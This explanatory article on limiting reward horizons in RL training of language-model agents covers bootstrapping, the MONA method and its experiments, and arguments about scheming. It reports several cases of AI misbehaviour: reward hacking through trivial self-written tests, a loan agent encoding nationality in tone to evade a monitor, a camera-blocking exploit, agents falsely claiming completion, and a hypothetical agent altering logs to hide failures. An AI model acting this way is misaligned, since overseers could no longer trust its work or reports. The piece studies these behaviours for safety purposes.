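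Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. The trained model also explored more varied moves in Minesweeper. These results show that cross-episode credit changes what a language model learns, though they don't show directly that the model gives up reward in one attempt to gain more in the next, as Krueger and colleagues' agents did. *MAGE* (2026) similarly trains a model to play games against opponents over a sequence of episodes, with a memory that carries over and the reward taken from the final episode. A reviewer who reads "episode" in a description of either method could easily underestimate the reward horizon.

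### How later consequences get back in

Even with a fixed maximum length, later consequences can still affect the training of earlier actions. One common route is a value estimate added at the cut-off. Some algorithms train a second model to predict how much reward will follow from a given state. When the time limit interrupts an episode, the software can add this prediction to the reward collected so far, a technique known as bootstrapping. For an episode that stops at step T, the total credited to an action at step t becomes

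reward from t to T + γ^(T − t) × estimated value of the state at T

Suppose again that γ is 1, the episode ends at step 50, and an action gives a reward of −1 now and 5 at step 60. Without the estimate, the action scores −1. If the predictor has learned that the state at step 50 leads to a reward of 5, the action scores 4. The predictor can learn this from other 50-step episodes that start closer to the reward or reach the same state earlier.

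Pardo and colleagues recommend this technique for tasks that have no natural end, and their results show that it removes the limit completely. In a small grid world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching one goal and 20 for reaching another, loses 1 point per move, and has three steps per episode. An agent that knows how much time is left and treats the time limit as a real ending goes to the nearest goal if it can reach it in time, and otherwise stays where it is. With an estimate added at the cut-off, the agent always heads for the 50-point goal, however few steps remain. The one-legged robot, trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

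Anyone who shortens episodes in a long task has to decide whether to include an estimate of the reward available after the cut-off. Without the estimate, the agent has no reason to leave things in good order when the episode ends, but including it gives the agent a reason to prepare for what comes afterwards, which the limit was supposed to prevent. In their robot experiments, Pardo and colleagues added the estimate by changing only how the training software handled the last state of an interrupted episode, so a reviewer could easily miss the difference.

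A value predictor can also leak when the software treats the cut-off as a real ending. If the predictor doesn't know how much time remains, it averages over early and late visits to the same state, so it can assign value to rewards that are out of reach. Including the remaining time in its input fixes this. Methods that use only the rewards collected, such as REINFORCE, don't have this problem. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models work this way. They add that some researchers see benefits in using a learned value predictor for long tasks, so this leak could become more common.

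A score can include effects that come after the episode ends. Bansal and colleagues wanted to stop agents from improving their results by neglecting the business in its last days, so their final score subtracts the value of stock that the business probably can't sell before it expires. It also subtracts an estimate of the sales lost over the next 28 days because earlier failed deliveries led customers to order less. This is sensible for a benchmark of business skill, but training a model on the score would reward it for its expected effect on customers' orders in the four weeks after the episode ends. The reward horizon would therefore be longer than 90 days. The horizon also extends past the episode when grading is delayed, for example if a grader scores code a month later by how many bugs its users have reported.

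Selection among whole training runs can favour longer-term behaviour even when each run rewards only short-term results. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains 1,000 agents, has each play 100 games of StarCraft and keeps the one that does best in the last game. If sacrificing earlier games could help an agent do better in the last one, this selection would favour agents that did so. Even without an automated population, a developer who trains eight versions of a model and releases the one that does best on week-long tasks is selecting for whatever helps over a week. Carlsmith notes that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from the training updates themselves. That seems likely for a single choice among eight models, but less so when a program repeats the selection thousands of times during training, as population-based training can.

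Agents can affect later episodes through anything that carries over, such as a notes file, a shared code repository or a simulated customer who remembers how the agent behaved. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the agent starts a new conversation each morning but keeps a notebook of up to 16 files. One score covers all 90 conversations, although they would appear as separate conversations in a log.

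If each conversation had its own score, a plain policy-gradient method would not directly reward the agent for leaving useful notes, because the later reward would update only the later actions. With the notebook in place, selection among runs, or the kind of correlation that misled Q-learning, could still favour leaving them. Restoring every file and service from a clean copy between episodes prevents this. Arbital's *Problem*, a post from Paul Christiano's AI control blog, assumes a learner that maximises its reward in each episode independently, and suggests resetting the learner between episodes as a crude way to keep them separate.

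### Testing a particular training run

A reviewer can start by listing, for each reward, the latest event that could change it and the earliest action whose update uses that reward. The longest gap between the two is the horizon that the updates create, which may be longer than the episode length in the settings. The reviewer also needs to know how the developer chose among training runs, because the code that calculates the updates won't show this.

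To catch what the reviewer overlooked, the developer can add an option to some training tasks that lowers the agent's reward by 1 in the current episode and raises it by 5 in the next, then check whether the trained agent chooses it. The option has to be present during training because the aim is to find out whether the updates reinforce choosing it. A capable model that encounters the option only in a later evaluation might choose it for other reasons, such as a general habit of planning ahead.

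The result means little without two comparison runs. In one, the gain arrives within the same episode. If the agent doesn't learn to take the option even then, the task is too hard or the training too short, and the main test is uninformative. Krueger and colleagues kept their environments extremely simple for this reason. In the other, the option lowers reward by 1 and never brings a gain, which shows how often the agent picks it by accident.

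One training run isn't enough to rule out the problem. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents cooperated in only a third of the runs. At that rate, a single run would miss this behavior two times out of three, five runs would miss it about 13% of the time, and ten runs about 2%. Ten runs are practical for a small model but probably not for a large one.

Even if a small model passes the test, a larger one may fail it. In the news simulation, population-based training shifted users more than ordinary training did only once the recommender's accuracy exceeded 60%. Below that, it sometimes shifted them less. A developer who tests the limit on a small model therefore needs to repeat the test as the models become more capable, and whenever the training algorithm changes.

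## Limiting the reward horizon by judging each step

Short episodes and heavy discounting also discourage useful groundwork whose benefits come only after the limit. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, can help by scoring each step for how useful it looks. These scores are called process-based rewards because they don't depend on what the step led to. The overseer can supply the foresight that a short horizon takes away, but adding these scores to a training run doesn't shorten the horizon by itself.

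### Why step rewards alone don't shorten the horizon

Write a₀ for the overseer's score for the action in question, a₁ for the score at the next step, and so on. If the developer adds these scores to the ordinary rewards and otherwise trains as before, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

(r₀ + a₀) + γ(r₁ + a₁) + γ²(r₂ + a₂) + … + γⁿ(rₙ + aₙ)

An early action still earns credit for everything that follows, and it now also earns credit for raising the overseer's later scores. The horizon shrinks only when the developer stops crediting the action with the later brackets, which leaves

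r₀ + a₀

This second formula is the objective of MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic because it ignores every later reward, while the approval, a₀, is non-myopic because the overseer considers the rest of the task when choosing it. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

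Uesato and colleagues proposed step-level feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in *Let's verify step by step* (2023). David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that some people once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does, but that the term now usually refers to rewards for individual steps that training still adds together.

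Some later methods calculate step rewards from the final result, which MONA forbids. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the outcome of a successful run into the model's prompt and measures how likely each action is given that outcome. Actions that are likelier than the run's average get extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method succeeded 73.8% of the time on a simulated shopping site, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, and 91.4% of the time on simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6%. Each step gets its own credit, but that credit depends on how the run ended, so the reward horizon is the whole episode.

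### How MONA works

The agent works through the whole task as usual. The training software then cuts the recorded trajectory into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update on them. The agent still learns every stage of a long task, but it learns each stage separately.

The following example adds invented numbers to the earlier case of a coding agent that writes its own tests. An overseer scores the tests, and the code's score is the share of those tests it passes.

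| Agent's choice at the first step | Score for the tests | Later score for the code | Credit under ordinary training (γ = 1) | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they raise the code score by 0.4 and the overseer marks them down by only 0.1. The overseer could prevent this only by marking them down by more than 0.4, which would require some idea of how much the agent gains from them. Under MONA, training favours the thorough tests if the overseer prefers them at all. The overseer doesn't have to notice the exploit, or even know that it is possible.

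At the second step, MONA still rewards the agent for passing whatever tests it has written, so if those tests happen to be trivial, trivial code will score well. But MONA removes the agent's reason to write trivial tests in order to get that score.

Farquhar and colleagues express this in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it. They prove that an ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards in the episode, while a MONA agent has them only over the current reward, the current approval and the immediate result of its action. The incentive to control approval is still a risk, because the agent can gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

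MONA's performance depends on the quality of the overseer's approval. If the approval for each step equals the future reward an expert could expect after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the expert's policy is optimal, so is the agent's. But these results measure performance by the reward as written. If an exploit earns the most reward, approval that correctly predicted the highest available reward would favour the exploit, so MONA's safety depends on the overseer not approving the steps that lead to it.

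A developer can also count the next few rewards in full during training and use approval for everything after that. This gives a sharper cutoff than discounting, but consequences beyond the window can still affect training indirectly. With a window of two steps, the credit for an action includes the next reward. That reward depends on the agent's next action, which training has shaped using the reward one step later. Farquhar and colleagues expect the effect to be milder than that of ordinary training but hard to predict.

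Widening the window doesn't always improve performance either. Lindner gave Filan an example with two paths. One gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the better path by luck. An agent that counts the first two takes the worse path, because they add up to 9 rather than −9, and ends up with a total of −91 instead of 91.

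### The coding experiment

The first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues closely resembles the worked example. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems and set aside another 500 for evaluation. The agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but the researchers didn't instruct it to check whether the tests covered the problem. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

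The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They believe this subtly changed what the agent explored. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the exploit, while MONA avoided it, but the agent learned nothing new with MONA.

For the first few hundred training steps, both agents got better at coding, although the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent instead used Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing functions that returned a constant.

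The ordinary agent scored higher on the training reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The training curves show that the MONA agents tried weak tests but did not adopt them.

How far the result carries over depends partly on the weight given to the test score. Training gave it only a tenth of the weight of the code score, so a perfect score for test quality was worth no more than passing one extra test out of ten. Under ordinary training, no realistic scoring of the tests could have offset the gain from trivial tests. A developer who gave the test score more weight might see less of the exploit without MONA.

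Filan pointed out that trivial tests are perfectly correct, so an overseer who judged only correctness would have no reason to prefer thorough ones. In the worked example, both choices would then score 0.8, so MONA would not favour either. Lindner replied that the model would probably not start out writing trivial tests, and MONA would not push it towards them. But he thinks the tests stayed good mainly because the scoring model also had some bias towards comprehensive tests, even though nobody had asked for it. He considers this a fair imitation of a human reviewer, who would find ten copies of one test odd without being able to say what was wrong. The researchers didn't run a version that scored correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how MONA performs when the overseer has no preference for thorough tests.

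### The loan experiment

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, with accepting correct for every Welsh applicant and rejecting correct for every English one. A monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, and the agent then received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

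An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on the decision. Over five runs per method, agents trained with MONA scored close to that maximum, while agents trained the ordinary way scored near-perfectly. Both groups almost completely avoided the monitor's penalty.

To find out how the ordinary agent did it, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh woman who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English woman with the same figures had very little disposable income.

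In this made-up task, MONA lowered measured accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The lost accuracy came entirely from a factor that the designers didn't want the agent to use. In a real task, a developer who sees only the lower score may not be able to tell whether the agent has lost an exploit or a legitimate skill.

One accidental run is evidence that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. The researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The reward for correct decisions was enough to produce the hidden signal. The researchers advise against combining a monitor's score with full-horizon training unless the developer can tolerate this kind of hidden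 reasoning.

MONA removes the agent's reason to put a hidden signal into the summary, but if the summaries happened to carry some trace of nationality, the second step would still reward the agent for using it. Lindner told Filan that with stronger training, the agent might have found such a trace. He considers such an accident more likely here, where the signal is a single yes-or-no fact, than in tasks where the agent would have to pass along more information.

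### The camera experiment

Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent pushes two boxes towards a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns 1 for every box and loses 0.01 per move. If it first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 moves, and it would take 100 to cancel out the reward for the second box, so this exploit always increases the agent's total reward.

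This world is small enough for a program to calculate the best action in every position for any lookahead from 1 to 50 steps. The researchers used the expected future reward of a policy that pushes in only one box as the approval. With a lookahead of one step, which is MONA, the agent did what the designers wanted. As the lookahead grew, the agent started to block the camera, first from positions where the exploit needed the fewest moves.

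They then added random errors to the approval to imitate a less competent overseer. The agent now needed more lookahead to complete the task, but the exploit still appeared at about the same lookahead, so the range of safe and useful settings narrowed. Lindner recalled to Filan that this range still ran from about five to fifteen steps, and that the errors did less damage than he had expected. He also called random errors fairly benign. An overseer who consistently favours certain bad steps could do more damage.

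A longer lookahead was safe in a version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. This is little help in choosing a lookahead, because designers usually don't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO, with ten runs per method, and got the same result. They also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the exploit. MONA can work both by making an agent less likely to come across an exploit and by not reinforcing an exploit it has found, but only the second can explain the unlearning.

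The researchers also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no lasting exploit for MONA to prevent.

### Heath's reproduction and learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when a trained model supplies the approval instead.

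Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data released by Farquhar and colleagues. The agent trained with ordinary PPO blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath didn't repeat the full training, so this was not an independent replication.

For the learned approval, he trained two simple classifiers on examples of agent behaviour. One estimated the chance that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the exploit. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

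Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. His runs were also very short. The best one used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most runs used a single random seed. Longer training might produce a competent agent or cause the exploit to reappear.

Another problem is that the second classifier needs examples labelled as exploits, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise an exploit. A learned overseer for a real task would have to work without those labels, or at least against exploits that no one had labelled.

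### How outcomes get back into the approval

MONA can lose its effect completely if overseers check how a step turned out before judging it, which they naturally want to do. Suppose the overseer in the worked example waits for the code score and adds it to the score for the tests. Trivial tests then get an approval of 1.7 and thorough ones 1.4, as in ordinary training, even though the software credits each step only with its own reward.

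Farquhar and colleagues tested a less obvious version on the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. Although the frozen copy couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent, the agent learned to sway the copy's decisions through the tone of the summaries and began to convey nationality again.

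They describe six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The main language-model experiments used the second.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | Turns down good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Turns down good plans whose value the overseer can't see |
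| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecast may include the reward from an exploit without revealing the exploit |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the resulting reward | Rewards any exploit that also works in the simulator |
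| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the resulting reward | The same as ordinary training |

The rule against looking at outcomes is somewhat flexible. In the comments on a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, their co-author Rohin Shah recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He expects this to be mostly safe and to prevent many simple errors. It does extend the reward horizon, because the approval then covers whatever happens between the action and the next screen, however long that takes.

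Expected outcomes can also affect the reward if an overseer judges a step by imagining where it will lead. Filan raised an argument that Richard Ngo had made in 2020, in which an AI system is writing a book and a person judges the first paragraph by picturing the finished work. The person expects the book to sell well but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda, and so approves the first step of a harmful plan.

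Lindner agreed that such a plan could score well under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it. The agent would have to come across a first step that already looked better than the honest alternatives, and most preparations for an exploit look odd or pointless. Filan replied that the danger is an overseer who foresees a good result but not how the agent will achieve it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result won't reward the step, and one who foresees both the result and the method will object.

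Lindner found it hard to think of realistic cases with a single human judge, though he accepted that a prediction market could fail in this way. Filan suggested delegation as another case. If the agent sets up a company or starts another program with a sensible-looking goal, the overseer can predict that the company or program will meet its goal without knowing what it will do along the way. Lindner called this the key problem in designing how the overseer gives approval, and said he and his colleagues have no general answer. For tasks that involve delegation, a developer shouldn't rely on MONA without separate checks on whatever the agent sets up.

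### Good plans that the overseer can't recognise

A MONA agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see the point of its first step. Farquhar and colleagues think such an agent would have had great difficulty finding move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that baffled experts at first but turned out to be excellent. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because of this limitation and because developers can still catch and correct most reward hacking.

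The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, noted that neither Lee nor the commentators dismissed the move once they saw it. He said that people can't see the value of some openings discovered by Go programs from the first move alone, but can after looking about ten moves ahead in a game of around 200. An overseer with time to analyse, or a team that debates each step, could approve moves they wouldn't have thought of. Lindner makes the same argument about research, saying he can often recognise a good proposal that he wouldn't have come up with.

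Filan proposed training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement of positions as the approval signal, then measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur. Playing strength in Go can be measured exactly and nobody disputes who won, so the result would show how much skill MONA gives up when the reward has no flaw. The experiments so far can't show this, because Farquhar and colleagues designed every task around a flawed reward.

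### Exploits within a single step

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit inside one step. In the coding experiment, agents sometimes wrote a function that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers had to discourage this separately with a penalty on long code. Flattery is another example, since a chatbot can please its user with a single reply. Lindner told Filan that training on human ratings usually scores one response at a time, so it is already close to MONA, and chatbots trained that way still flatter people.

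The choice of step size determines how much protection MONA gives. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step short enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it, with a margin for safety. Within those limits, Lindner would choose the longest step possible, because it gives the agent more room to find good solutions. For example, a developer might judge the agent's approach after an hour of work instead of scoring the result of a full day. A more capable agent can do more in an hour, so a step that was safe for one model may be too long for the next.

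### Whether approval could teach long-range goals

Carlsmith raised a different objection in 2023, before MONA had its name. He considered training a model on short episodes and rewarding it when its behaviour seems likely to lead to good long-term results, such as a company's profits a year later. If this training works, the model may learn to pursue those results for their own sake. Its goals would then extend beyond the episode, which is the condition for scheming that short episodes were meant to avoid.

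He gives two reasons for concern. The first is that this training directs the model's reasoning towards the distant future, and the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead it looks. If the overseer thinks three years ahead when scoring a five-minute step, the model has reason to learn to do the same. The second is that the overseer's predictions distinguish less well between plans than real outcomes would. The overseer may expect a plan to be good for the company in three years but be unable to tell whether it would also seriously harm others, whereas a reward based on what actually happened could take that harm into account. The same scores could therefore reinforce several different long-range goals, some of them dangerous.

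Carlsmith also sees reasons this might not happen. The model could learn to please the overseer in the moment without caring about the company. And if the overseer judges well and is hard to manipulate, a model that wants the company to do well would gain little by gaming its training. He still thinks such models are at risk of scheming.

MONA's developers have addressed the concern without replying to Carlsmith by name. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish foresight that comes from the reward from foresight that comes from optimization. When foresight comes from the reward, a person has decided which actions look valuable for the future, so people should be able to understand the agent's long-term plans. They concede that there are no guarantees, because an agent might have goals that differ from its reward, reason about its own situation, and choose a step that commits its later selves to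 those goals. MONA gives it no incentive to do so, but an agent that is good in other ways might turn out to do it anyway. In his interview with Filan, Lindner agreed that MONA mainly targets bad behaviour that training rewards, not goals that a model picks up for other reasons.

These replies explain only why training wouldn't reinforce a plan that the overseer finds incomprehensible, but Carlsmith asks what a model comes to want after training has reinforced thousands of plans that the overseer liked. The experiments can't answer his question, because the language-model tasks ended after two steps and gave an agent with longer-range goals almost no opportunity to act on them.

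## What an agent trained on short episodes does when it runs for longer

A developer who has trained an agent on 30-minute episodes may hope that it will also behave modestly over a 72-hour run, since training never rewarded its actions for consequences that far away. Whether it does depends on both its abilities and its goals, and one may extend further ahead than the other. The agent might work competently on the third day while caring about nothing beyond the next half hour, or it might care about the distant future but lack the skill to affect it. The evidence on abilities comes from experiments, mostly with small models, while the dispute about goals has so far relied more on argument.

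### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that require the same decision rules and reasoning but differ only in how many actions the agent needs to finish. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make reinforcement learning severely unstable. A longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong and makes it harder to work out which earlier decisions led to the final result.

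Kim and colleagues shortened the tasks either by giving the agent larger actions that each bundle several steps or by breaking the overall goal into subgoals. They report steadier training and better performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained on the shortened tasks also did better on longer versions with no further training, an effect the researchers call horizon generalization.

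The study's main model was Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's summary, *horizon length*. The summary also lists checks on a 4-billion-parameter model and on closed models including GPT-5-mini. It reports that training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again during training. In these tasks, the length an agent could learn from did not reliably predict the length it could handle.

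Bundling several actions into one step lowers the configured step count, but it doesn't tighten a reward-horizon limit measured in hours, because the final reward still covers every action in the bundle.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) measured transfer one length at a time in *H1*. They chained school-level maths problems together so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next, and rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for the final answer. Training started with single problems, then moved to chains of two, three, four and five.

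Before training, the model solved 6.7% of chains of four problems. After training only on chains of up to three, it solved 15.6%. Training on chains of up to four raised its success rate on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.2%, and then training on chains of five added less than one percentage point.

Training on single problems alone did much less. It raised success on two-problem chains from 35% to 39%, compared with 56% when the training included chains of two. Motwani and colleagues explain this by treating the link between problems as a separate skill. They write the chance that the model is still correct after problem j as

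sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

where p is its accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is its reliability at whatever else a chain of that length demands, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5% of pairs if only p mattered. It solved 35%, which puts σ₂ at about 0.51. An episode that consists of one problem gives the model no practice at this.

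This weakness need not apply to MONA, which shortens only the credit for each step and still has the agent practise the whole task.

### A case where the skills did not carry over

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports much weaker transfer to longer tasks for Qwen3-1.7B. After supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate worked examples) on four-step tasks, the model completed every four-step test but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones.

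Early mistakes that spoil later steps can't be the whole explanation, because the model also made errors in a separate test where the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps and asked only for the next action. After the fourth step, it chose correctly 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% of the time in sixteen-step tasks. At 69% accuracy, it would get four choices in a row right about 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed, and at 50% it would almost never get twelve in a row right.

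Kim and colleagues used the same model, so its size doesn't explain the difference. The training method might, since one group of models learned from reward and the other from imitation, but the tasks also differed. The longer tasks in *State Representation* also produced more and larger intermediate documents, so the model may have struggled with the amount of material rather than the number of steps.

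Either result could therefore hold for a new agent. A developer can't assume that short training will leave the agent incompetent over long runs, which would limit the harm it could plan, or that the agent will stay competent, which customers pay for.

### When the agent decides that it has finished

The length of training episodes also affects when an agent stops. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to operate websites. They capped training attempts at 10 steps in one version and 30 in another, and in a third they raised the cap from 10 to 30 during training. The agent learned only from attempts that succeeded before the cap. According to a co-author's account, *Zero Intervention, Short Thinking, and More Actions*, the cap applied only in training. In evaluation, the agents had enough steps to end every run themselves.

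The table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed on two standard collections of web tasks.

| Cap during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| 10 steps, rising to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

When the step cap was removed, the agent trained on 10 steps still beat the one trained on 30, but it tended to announce that it had finished when it hadn't. According to the co-author, attempts that succeed within 10 steps come mostly from easy tasks, so the agent learns to end its runs too readily. An agent trained with a cap of 5 steps also quit early, even though it was free to continue.

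The 30-step agent had the opposite problem and drifted into aimless browsing. A successful 30-step attempt usually includes some wasted steps, and this kind of training reinforces those too. Shen and colleagues saw that agents trained with a cap of 20 steps at first learned to associate trying random links with success.

The rising cap partly avoided both faults. Early in training, an agent looking for a well-reviewed apple pie recipe kept returning to the first one it had found. After the cap rose, the agent learned to go back to the list and try others.

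*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes a similar range of behaviour in command-line agents. It compares models trained at four lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. The 4K model stopped too soon, and the 16K model often carried on too long. In failed attempts at one simple task, the 16K model often had a working script, found a small formatting flaw, and then either repeated itself without making progress or broke the script trying to fix it. On another task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, with an average of 23 rounds of interaction, while the 8K model succeeded in five of eight, with an average of 13. Eight attempts are too few to establish that difference in success, but the 16K model's successful runs were also longer across all the tasks.

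An agent's habit of stopping early is a poor substitute for a run limit. The agent stops because it misjudges its own work, so the operator receives a false report of success. The habit may also be easy to override. When Shen and colleagues asked their untrained agent to think again after it declared a task complete, it changed its action about a quarter of the time. Any software that sends such messages automatically can extend a run without human involvement.

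### What small models can show about frontier agents

Most of the figures above come from models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on tasks that usually took no more than a few dozen steps. The strongest agents were already far ahead of these models in 2025. Shen and colleagues' best score on WebVoyager was 64.8%, while the closed systems they list from OpenAI and Anthropic reached 87.0% and 84.1%.

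The small models show that agents can do useful work for longer than their training episodes lasted, but they don't give a ratio for predicting how an agent trained on 30-minute episodes will perform after three days. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept the decision rules the same at every length, whereas a real three-day job will probably involve situations on the second day that didn't come up on the first. Larger models have difficulty too. *R-Horizon*, a benchmark of chained problems, found that even the most advanced reasoning models it covered lost significant accuracy.

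A developer has to measure the ratio for each agent. It could run the agent for one, two, four and eight times the length of its training episodes, on tasks whose correct results are known. Success rates alone would not reveal the faults described above, so the developer should separately count false claims of completion and runs that continued after the work was done. The test should also use the same software the agent will run with in actual use, including any message that tells it to keep going.

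### Whether the agent's goals stretch too

An agent that works well on the third day of a run may be choosing a sensible next step each time, or it may be pursuing a long-term goal. The experiments mostly measured success rates and running times, which can be the same in both cases.

As Carlsmith's gold-coin example showed, training in ten-minute windows may never penalise a model for having a goal of collecting coins for ever. Training does discourage the longer goal when pursuing it lowers the score within the window, as it would if the model spent eight of its ten minutes building a mine for tomorrow and so collected fewer coins. The long-range goals that survive are those that never lower the score, either because they call for the same behaviour within the window or because the model has worked out that it should score well for now, which Carlsmith calls training-gaming.

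He points out that this reasoning applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes. No training process can directly penalise a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in five trillion years. By that argument alone, lengthening episodes from minutes to weeks would not affect whether a model's goals extend past the end of an episode.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a scheming model may need not just a goal but also habits such as paying attention to distant consequences and predicting them well, and month-long episodes would build more of these habits than five-minute ones. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a whole month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future. He considers whether simplicity could support this intuition,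 but it isn't clear to him that "five minutes" is a meaningfully simpler idea than "a month".

None of this gives developers a number for choosing between hour-long and day-long episodes. There is a stronger argument for the shorter episode: a model that seeks only the reward within the episode has less time for a takeover attempt to pay off.

### How short training could produce long-range goals

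In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems will gain power through superior long-range planning. A commenter on their post argues that systems could acquire long-term goals even if nobody wanted to use them for long-term planning, and describes two ways this could happen.

Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for how well its software does in the first hour after release, as measured by logs, resource use and user reports. This rewards good software, but it also rewards software that hides problems, for example by altering the logs or faking the reports. Weeks later, the company talks to some users directly and discovers the concealment. It then marks those cases as bad and uses them to train the agent to avoid concealment.

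The agent could now learn to leave the measurements alone. It could also learn to interfere with them only in ways that nobody will discover later, which requires it to consider what people might find out in the coming weeks. The nominal episode is still one hour, but the reward for an action now depends on something that happens weeks later. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode has grown. If the company repeats this for every problem it finds, training will leave in place only the failures that the company can't find or can't correct.

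The same thing can happen without any training on the bad cases. In the reply's hypothetical example, 95% of systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The 95% interfere with the measurements whenever they can and get caught, so developers discard them and keep the 5%, whose good behaviour was strategic. The reply's author made a wild guess of a 40% chance that such interference would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

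One objection in the same discussion is that companies would have to ignore a danger that harms their own business. An employer loses money by using a system that hides its failures, just as it would from shoddy accounting, and some of the hidden damage would come to light. The response was that a company can quickly train away any problem visible enough to hurt profits, and that competition would push it to do so. Both could be right, since companies could notice the problem and then train away what they can see.

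This makes late discoveries a hazard for anyone who maintains a reward-horizon limit. Adding a late penalty to the original action breaks the limit. It is safer to use late discoveries to improve the measurement, so that it detects the same interference within the hour in the next training run. The selection problem remains if the company still chooses between models based on later evidence.

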